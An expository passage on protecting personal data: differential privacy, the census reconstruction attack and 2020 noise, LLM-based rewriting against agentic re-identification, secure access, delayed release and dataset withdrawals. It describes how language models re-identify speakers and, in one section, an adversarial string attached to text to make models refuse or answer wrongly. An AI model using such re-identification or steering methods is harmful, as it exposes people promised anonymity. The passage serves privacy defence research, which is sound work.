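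Relatives can weaken the guarantee because it protects one record at a time. Suppose five members of a family always catch the same infection, and all five are in the data. Whether the family had it can change a count by five, so an ε of 1 becomes 5 for that fact, and an analyst's belief in it could rise from 1% to 60%. Shared genes create a similar problem. The releaser can protect the whole family as one unit, but this requires more noise. The guarantee also depends on whether the unit is a person or an event. If the centre protects each visit with an ε of 0.1, the total ε for a member with 100 visits is 10.

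Programming mistakes can completely undo the guarantee. In 2012 Ilya Mironov showed that a common way of generating noise left traces in the last decimal places, because computers can store only certain fractions. Some published values could arise from a true total of 500 but not from 501, which would reveal the total despite the noise. Whole-number noise avoids that particular error.

The random numbers must also stay unpredictable, because anyone who reconstructs them, even decades later, can subtract the noise from every table. Software usually generates them by expanding a short secret number, called a seed, into a long random-looking sequence. The guarantee then holds only while nobody can recover the seed or break the generator. Random numbers drawn from a physical source and destroyed after use would protect the tables even from an analyst with unlimited computing power.

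### Rebuilding the 2010 census

The largest test of these ideas is the US census. In 2010 the Census Bureau protected its tables mainly by swapping some households between places before tabulating the records. It considered the swapped records too revealing to publish and released only a 10% sample, which identified no area smaller than 100,000 people. Yet it published tables for individual blocks, some with one resident.

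In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) reconstructed individual records from published tables. They used 34 of the 180 published sets of tables, containing about 5 billion independent statistics on 309 million people, or 16 per person. Each statistic is an equation that the hidden records must satisfy, and ordinary optimisation software can search for records that satisfy them all.

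One block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents, 12 of them Black and four White. Only one set of 16 records fits the block's tables, and in that set the man aged 67 to 69 is White. An analyst who knew from another source that a 68-year-old man lived there could learn his race from that record, whereas guessing the majority race would have been wrong.

Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected to the Bureau's earlier claim that it could re-identify up to 179 million people. He argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each would attach different identities to the records. Abowd and colleagues answered by calculating how far any two solutions for a block could differ. With ages in 38 groups, 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, had only one solution. Across the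 country, no two solutions could differ in more than 20.1% of records. Leaving out two of the tables on race would have reduced the number of people in single-solution blocks from 97 million to 83 million.

### The objection about chance matches

In 2022, Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper of the University of Minnesota raised a different objection, that the Census Bureau had not worked out how many of its reconstructed records would match real ones by chance. The Bureau had reported that about 46% matched exactly. Ruggles and Van Riper compared the omission to running a drug trial without a control group. In their simulation, people with random ages and sexes often matched someone on the same block, because large blocks contain so many combinations of age and sex. If everyone was also assigned the block's most common race and ethnicity, about 41% would match on every detail.

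This is a strong objection to the 46%, because it supplies the baseline guess that the Bureau had left out. Bureau officials replied in 2023 that the right comparison is between what an analyst could learn with a person's record in the data and without it. Abowd and colleagues then focused on people whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common combination on their block, so that always guessing the most common combination would be wrong for all of them. In the perfectly reconstructed blocks, an analyst who already knew who lived there could infer the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million such people with 95% accuracy.

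Chance can't explain that result, so the 2010 tables disclosed something about these people. It is less clear how much this would have harmed them, because a neighbour often knows someone's race already. Abowd and colleagues point out that the same method could reveal a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or more tenants than a lease allows, but this experiment reconstructed only block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. Many of the researchers had worked for the Bureau, which was defending its new system.

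### The choice for 2020

For 2020, the Bureau added random whole numbers to counts at every level from the nation down to the block. It then adjusted the results so that no count was negative and smaller areas added up to larger ones. It added no noise to the state populations that determine seats in Congress. For the data used to draw voting districts, it set ε at 19.61 (17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing), with a δ of one in ten billion.

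An ε of 17.14 would allow an analyst's belief to rise from 1% to more than 99.999%, so the formal limit alone gives individuals very little protection. The Bureau spread this total over many tables and areas, and an analyst would have to exploit all of them perfectly to reach the limit. Abowd and colleagues report that the 2020 system defeated their reconstruction attack and kept the data accurate enough for redistricting, while each alternative failed to do one or the other. That is good evidence about a known attack, but differential privacy was appealing because its guarantee didn't depend on such evidence.

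Many users complained about accuracy, and Benjamin Osborne of the Center for Renewing America, a policy group, called the results "statistical fiction". The noise is as likely to lower a count as to raise it, but published counts can't be negative. Removing negative numbers raises small counts on average, and since the totals are fixed, large counts have to fall. This fits the pattern that Columbia Gorge News describes, in which rural populations tend to gain and urban ones to lose.

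Alabama sued to block the system, but the case was dropped, and states across the country drew their districts with the noisy data, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026).

### The ban on noise and the 2030 census

On 4 June 2026 the US Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned noise in the Bureau's statistical products. Its order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (Department of Commerce, 2026), makes coarsening (rounding, grouping or publishing ranges) the preferred method. The Bureau may withhold figures only as a last resort. According to the Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban also covers record swapping and synthetic data, but not products the Bureau has already published.

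Coarsening can protect people, but it provides no guarantee when an agency publishes many overlapping tables. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, gives the example of a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The Bureau publishes only combined employee counts, to hide the count for each firm. Suppose North Bend's two firms employ 50 people, the county's two bottlers employ 30, and the only publicly owned firms, North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler, employ 40. Subtracting 30 from 50 shows that North Bend's brewery has 20 more employees than South Bend's bottler. Together they have 40, so the brewery has 30.

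Dwork writes that the Bureau had planned to use differential privacy again in 2030. John Abowd, who led its adoption as the Bureau's chief scientist, told NPR that the plans for redistricting data would need a complete redesign, and that most mapmakers would probably find the coarsened data unusable. The Bureau's leaders said in August that they were not discontinuing any products, according to Hart's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026). But they conceded that the ban would prevent them from publishing some data, as Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reported.

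As of December 2026, the details for the 2030 census remain unsettled. The Bureau plans to publish a demonstration product for comment in mid-2027, and a new administration could revoke the order before the census. The current administration also proposed in September to remove the questions on race and ethnicity, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census*. The census would then no longer collect the facts that Abowd and colleagues inferred, but analysts could still try to reconstruct whatever else the tables describe. Individual returns from 2030 will stay closed until 2102, so coarsened tables would have to protect them against 72 years of better methods and new auxiliary data.

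### Synthetic data, text and images

Synthetic data consists of invented records that imitate the patterns in real ones. If the program that generates them has no formal privacy guarantee, it may copy an unusual person almost exactly, such as the leisure centre's only 93-year-old who swims every morning. Even when it copies nobody, the patterns it preserves can be used to infer facts about real people. Templ and colleagues trained a model on synthetic records, and it predicted the marital status of people in the original file with 82% accuracy. They offer this only as an illustration and give no baseline for comparison.

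A synthetic data generator can have a guarantee if it learns from the real records only through a differentially private procedure. The guarantee then covers any number of synthetic records, because producing them doesn't use the real records again. The releaser should publish ε, δ and the unit of protection, and include in ε and δ the privacy loss from any private data used to choose the generator's settings. An analyst can still infer things about people from general patterns in the synthetic records.

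Comment cards and photographs are much harder to publish with a guarantee, because almost everything in them comes from one person. Suppose a member's card could contain any of a million different texts. Randomised response can be extended to k possible answers by publishing the true one with probability

> e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

and otherwise one of the others at random. With an ε of 1, the centre would publish her real card about three times in a million, and even with an ε of 8 only 0.3% of the time. A photograph has vastly more possible versions.

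The centre could instead publish a noisy count of the cards that mention the warm pool, or train a differentially private generator and publish invented cards. Either might satisfy a manager who wants to know what members complain about. A linguist studying how people phrase complaints would need the real cards, because a generator with a small ε would tend to lose any phrase that only one member used. The centre could release the real cards only with weaker protection.

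## Rewriting, restricting, delaying and withdrawing records

Like the linguist, someone studying how 400 professionals describe their own mistakes needs the real records. A data holder whose users need individual records can still rewrite them, restrict who sees them, delay publication, or withhold them. These options protect people for different lengths of time, and each limits research in some way.

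### One model guesses and another removes the clues

*Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) proposed using two language models in a loop to remove the indirect clues that ordinary redaction misses. One model guesses facts such as the writer's age or home town and explains which words led to each guess. The other makes those words vaguer. The first model then tries again on the new version, without seeing the old one, and the loop repeats until it can't guess anything more or a set number of rounds is reached.

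The reader might infer from the mentions of the warm pool and the steps on member 4471's card that the member had an operation. The editor could shorten the card to "Lovely to be back, though I'm taking it gently." If the reader still suspected an injury, another round of editing might leave only "Lovely to be back", and the manager would no longer learn from the card that anyone values the warm pool.

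Staab and colleagues tried the loop on comments by 426 Reddit users. GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the labelled facts from the original comments, 66.3% after commercial redaction, 45.3% after three rounds of the loop and 41.6% after five. Precise facts were the easiest to hide. After three rounds, GPT-4 inferred 1.3% of the cities but 46% of the countries.

The loop hides a fixed list of attributes, but an agent looking for a name will use any detail it can search for. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, therefore tested rewriting against agents with web search. They used 53 of the 1,250 Anthropic interviews, all ones in which an agent had already identified the speaker, or a small group that included the speaker, with evidence they could check. In their method, AURA, an agent first lists the details in each transcript that could lead to a name. The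 loop then finds the risky passages, and a model writes several vaguer replacements for each. AURA keeps the version that leaks least, and if versions tie, it keeps the one with the most research value.

| Version of the 53 transcripts | Speakers still identified | Research content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Names and similar details redacted | 26 to 40 | 96% |
| Loop from Staab and colleagues | 10 to 12 | 66% |
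| AURA, details chosen for each transcript | 0 to 7 | 72% to 76% |
| Words replaced with differential privacy (ε of 10 per word or word fragment) | 0 | 0% |

The ranges for speakers cover three attacking models. Research content is the share of links that another model could still recover, out of 4,758 links between a fact about a speaker and something that speaker said. AURA kept over 96% of the facts about what people had said, so most of the lost facts were about who had said it. From transcripts like these, a researcher could still learn that people hide mistakes, but perhaps not whether junior nurses hide more than surgeons do.

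Rewritten text can lose much of its meaning and still read well, so checking that it sounds natural is not enough. In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) trained a small model that rewrites text on the user's own computer. On synthetic comments, its rewrites cut a stronger model's accuracy at guessing eight attributes from 62% to 26%, and to 19.5% with more rounds. The score for preserved meaning, which is 1 for the original, fell to 0.61 and then to 0.42, while readability stayed above 0.98.

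Holders of confidential records may not want to send them to an AI company, but *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that loops of this kind are prone to "utility collapse" on smaller local models. AURA avoided this with mid-sized open models, which kept slightly more research content than the commercial model did.

### Why a later reader may succeed

In the main results from Staab and colleagues, GPT-4 made the guesses that guided the editing and also tested the final text. Text edited until GPT-4 stops guessing correctly will do well on a test that uses GPT-4. Staab and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of the model guiding the edits limits the method.

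When Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh penalised their editor only for correct guesses by the reader it was trained against, it learned to disguise clues just enough to mislead that reader. A stronger reader still inferred 43% of the attributes in the harder texts. When they penalised every confident guess, right or wrong, the editor deleted more clues and the stronger reader's figure fell to 38%. The difference is small, but both readers already existed, so the test doesn't show how large it would be with a future reader.

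AURA's results also depended on which model read the transcripts. On one set of rewritten transcripts, Gemini 3 Flash identified none of the 53 speakers and GPT-5.4-mini identified seven. A holder who had tried only Gemini would have reported complete success, although zero out of 53 is compatible with a true identification rate of up to 5.5%. Both models are much weaker than the best ones of December 2026.

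Better auxiliary data can improve re-identification more than better reasoning does. *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025) tested how well two versions of a small model, an ordinary one and a reasoning one, could fill in the masked details of 127 human-rights judgments. With general background documents, the ordinary version recovered 14.5% of the details and the reasoning version 15.3%. When the model could also search the original judgments, these figures rose to 48.7% and 57.2%.

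Deleting a clue from a text reduces the most that later readers can infer from it, unless they have the fact from elsewhere, but disguising the clue does not. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) concludes that sanitised text cannot withstand motivated adversaries, which is fair for disguised clues but too strong for deleted ones.

### Making a model refuse

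Some defences leave the information in place and act on the model instead. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE-RPS, a system that combines this with rewriting. TRACE is a version of the loop that also tells the editor which words most influenced the guess. It turned "a bloke in Montreal" into "a person in a city". RPS leaves the text unchanged but attaches a string of characters that makes a model decline to guess.

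A small Llama 2 model inferred 54% of the attributes from the original texts, 22% after TRACE, 1.7% with the string alone and 0.2% with both. But when GPT-4o first removed anything odd from the texts, accuracy with the string alone rose from 1.7% to 24%. The same cleaning raised a Llama 3.1 model's accuracy from zero to 34%. A human reader would ignore the string, and a later model might too.

Finding such a string requires access to a model's internals, so the researchers could use only TRACE against GPT-4o, where it cut accuracy from 71% to about 27%. A Qwen model tended to answer anyway, so they made a string that steered it towards a wrong answer, and its accuracy fell from 58% to 10%. An insurer who believed the wrong answers could still harm people. Someone forecasting what analysts will infer in 2035 should count only the protection TRACE provides, and only for the clues it deleted.

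### Restricting who sees the records

A holder can restrict access to records instead of altering them. In a secure research environment, approved researchers analyze the data on the holder's computers and take away only results that staff have checked.

| Control | What it prevents | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Secure environment | Downloading the whole file, if the export checks work | Results, quotations and trained models that leave |
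| Contract | Sharing by people who fear losing access | Copies held by anyone who breaks it or never signed it |
| Query limits | One user rebuilding records from many answers | Users who pool their answers |
| Staged access | A weakness reaching every user at once | Copies from earlier stages |

Query limits are hard to enforce because users can combine answers. Suppose the leisure centre answers only questions about groups of ten or more. One user asks how many members have had a joint replaced and gets the answer 500. Another asks the same question but excludes women in district 12 born on 9 March 1958, and gets 499. Both groups are well above the minimum size, but the difference between the two answers reveals that the swimmer has had a joint replaced.

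Quotations from text records can reveal who wrote them, because a current model can recognise some writers from a 150-word passage quoted in a research paper. Staff should therefore try to identify the person quoted before approving each quotation.

UK Biobank used vetting, a contract and a cloud platform, and still lost control of its data. Its *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) states that someone removed participants' data from the platform, in breach of the contract, before it appeared for sale. UK Biobank traced the data to three academic institutions and suspended their access, according to its *A message to our participants*. The Next Web's *UK Biobank’s 500,000 genomes were listed for sale on Alibaba* reports that an investigation a month earlier had found that UK Biobank data had leaked dozens of times through GitHub.

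Because of the controls, UK Biobank knew which institutions had held the data, could punish them, and got the listings removed, reportedly before any sale. If it had published the data openly, it would have had no contract to enforce. But it can't prove that no copies remain, and its response temporarily blocked all researchers from the database, including those at other institutions, as Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* reported.

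Inoue uses this case to argue that holders should keep supervising researchers after approving them. Holders can also limit what a leak would expose. NIHR BioResource (2026), another British collection of health data, says it gives each project only the data that project needs.

### Waiting before publication

The US government keeps individual census returns closed for 72 years. The rule began as an agreement between the Census Bureau and the National Archives in 1952, and Congress made it law in 1978. When the 1950 returns opened in April 2022, a man counted at 30 would have been 102, but people counted as children were in their seventies and eighties, and more than 20 million of them were probably still alive.

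Suppose a return listed the man as a patient in a mental hospital. By 2022 most of the harm had passed because he could no longer lose a job over it, but his grandchildren might still find the entry upsetting or worry about inheriting an illness. Waiting ends harm that depends on the person being alive, such as dismissal or blackmail, but some harm can fall on relatives instead if the fact also concerns them. Releasing a genome exposes the donor's children even if the release waits until the donor has died.

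A delay helps only if it outlasts other protection. If a fact stays sensitive for x years from now, an inference becomes feasible in z years and the holder waits d years before publishing, then

> years of exposure = x − (the larger of z and d)

or zero if that is negative. For a fact that stays sensitive for 30 years and becomes inferable in 12, a five-year delay gains nothing, because the exposure would be 18 years either way. A 20-year delay cuts it to ten.

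The tools for reading records also improve during the wait. After the 1940 census returns opened in 2012, volunteers spent months typing in names before people could search the whole country by name. The 1950 returns were searchable by name on the first day because software had already built an index from the handwriting. Waiting does give the holder one advantage, because it can test the records with the models available at release instead of forecasting what those models will be able to do.

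### Two withdrawals

Genetic studies often publish how common each of hundreds of thousands of variants is among patients with a disease. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) used to put these averages online for anyone. In August 2008 Nils Homer, David Craig and colleagues showed that someone who already had a person's DNA profile could tell whether that person was among the patients, which would reveal the diagnosis. For each variant they calculated

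> |y − r| − |y − s|

Here y is 0, ½ or 1, depending on how many copies of the variant the person carries. The variant's frequency is r in a reference population and s in the study. A positive result means the person is closer to the study group than to the reference. One patient in a thousand barely changes any single frequency, but the small shifts add up over many variants.

NIH moved the files behind an application process just before the paper appeared, although nobody knew of an actual victim. Later work showed where the attack was weak. In 2009 Rosemary Braun and colleagues found that it could wrongly place people in a study if the reference population didn't match them well. The same year Sriram Sankararaman and colleagues calculated how its power depends on the size of the study. Roughly,

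> signal in standard deviations = √(independent variants / people in the study)

With 50,000 independent variants, the signal is about 7 for a study of 1,000 people. For a study of 100,000, it is about 0.7, which is hard to tell from chance.

In November 2018 NIH reopened most of the summaries to everyone because it judged that the benefits to research outweighed the risk. It kept the restriction for studies that the submitting institutions considered sensitive, such as those of small isolated communities or stigmatising conditions. By then tens of millions of people had taken consumer DNA tests, so the genetic data needed for the attack was much easier to get, but many studies had grown too large for the attack to work well. The restriction had denied researchers easy access for ten years, and nobody knows how much harm it prevented.

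On 1 August 2016 Australia's health department released individual billing records for a random 10% of the population, about 2.9 million people, covering medical services back to 1984. It encrypted patient and doctor numbers, gave only years of birth and shifted dates by up to two weeks. In September Chris Culnane, Benjamin Rubinstein and Vanessa Teague of the University of Melbourne worked out how to decrypt the doctor numbers and told the department, which took the file down.

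On 28 September the government announced that it would make re-identifying published government data a crime. Its bill set a maximum sentence of two years in prison and would have applied from the day after the announcement. Ministers could have exempted researchers, but critics objected that the ban would discourage people from finding and reporting weaknesses and do little to deter criminals or anyone abroad. The bill lapsed in 2019 without passing.

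In December 2017 the Melbourne team reported that patients could be identified too. They found unique matches for seven well-known people, including three current or former members of parliament, using public facts such as dates of operations and childbirth, without decrypting any patient numbers. Because the file covered only a tenth of the population, some of the matching records could have belonged to other people. The report appeared 15 months after the file was withdrawn, and anyone who had kept a copy could have done the same work. A ban might have deterred a company that wanted to use such matches openly, but it would not have made the records harder to match.

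### Retesting after release

A holder should decide before release when to test again, who may close access and how to reach the people in the data. The time to the next test can come from the same odds used to forecast naming rates:

> years to next test = ln(highest acceptable odds / present odds) / ln(m)

For caution, m should be the fast growth rate. Suppose a stronger version of the AURA test names 14 of the 400 speakers from rewritten transcripts, and the institute would accept up to 40. With a ceiling of 70% and odds that quadruple each year, the next test is due within ten months. Some events should trigger one sooner:

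- A company releases a much stronger model, or the price of a search falls sharply.
- New auxiliary data appears, such as a leaked staff list or a speaker's memoir.
- Researchers break a similar dataset or find a new signal in that kind of record.
- Someone offers the data for sale, or a speaker reports that a colleague has recognised them.

If the speakers' transcripts are held in a secure environment, the institute can close access within hours of a bad result. If the transcripts have been published, it can only stop further instalments, ask known users to delete their copies and warn the speakers.

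The institute needs a contact list to warn the speakers. The list should leave out transcript numbers, so that a leak would reveal who took part but not who said what. The institute should write to every speaker, because a different agent may identify some whom the test missed. The letter should explain what the transcripts could reveal and offer help, without repeating details that would make speakers easier to identify. UK Biobank wrote to its participants about a week after finding the listings. It told them it had no evidence of anyone being identified against their will, which is limited reassurance because most re-identifications probably go unreported.

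### Four choices for the 400 interviews

An agent can already name 108 of the institute's speakers, and the middle forecast is 267 by December 2031. Suppose 40 research teams want the transcripts. Twenty-eight could use rewritten versions, 24 could meet the conditions for a secure environment, and four work at the institute and could use the transcripts without a release. These numbers are invented, but an institute could get real ones by asking the teams.

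| Choice | Speakers an agent could name now | In December 2031 | Studies possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | 108 | 267 | 40 |
| Rewriting | 0 to 14 | 38 to 176 | 28 |
| Restricted access | 0 without a leak | 26 on average | 24 |
| Non-publication | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The figures for rewriting apply AURA's results, up to seven speakers in 53, to the 108, and are probably too low for the best current agents. The forecast starts from the resulting 14 speakers and depends on whether the editor deleted the clues or only disguised them. If it deleted enough of them to lower the ceiling to 10%, an agent could name 38 speakers in 2031. If it only disguised them, the ceiling would still be 70% and an agent could name 176, so disguise would have delayed identification by about three and a half years.

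For restricted access, the table assumes a 2% chance of a leak each year, or about 10% by the end of 2031. This gives an average of 26 exposed speakers, although the likely outcomes are that either none or 267 are exposed. Given UK Biobank's experience, an institute might prefer to assume 10% a year, which raises the average to 109.

The table allows the institute to compare the number of people exposed with the research lost. Moving from non-publication to restricted access makes 20 more studies possible and exposes 26 speakers on average, or 1.3 per study. Moving from restricted access to full publication adds 16 studies and exposes 241 more speakers, or 15 per study. A study that helped hospitals prevent fatal errors might justify exposing one or two speakers, but exposing 15 is much harder to justify, especially to speakers who were promised anonymity.

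Lermen and colleagues note earlier research which found that withholding supposedly anonymous structured data was generally the only effective protection, and they suggest reconsidering text in the same way. Withholding these interviews would mean giving up most of the research to avoid a risk that a secure environment can reduce. Withholding them is the better choice if the institute can't run such an environment competently, or if exposure could put even one speaker in danger.

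The institute could also show each speaker what an agent found from their transcript and ask whether they still agreed to publication. It could then publish full transcripts only for those who agreed, minus any passages about colleagues who had no say. Speakers who made the most serious mistakes would probably refuse, so researchers who relied on the published transcripts would underestimate how bad the mistakes were.
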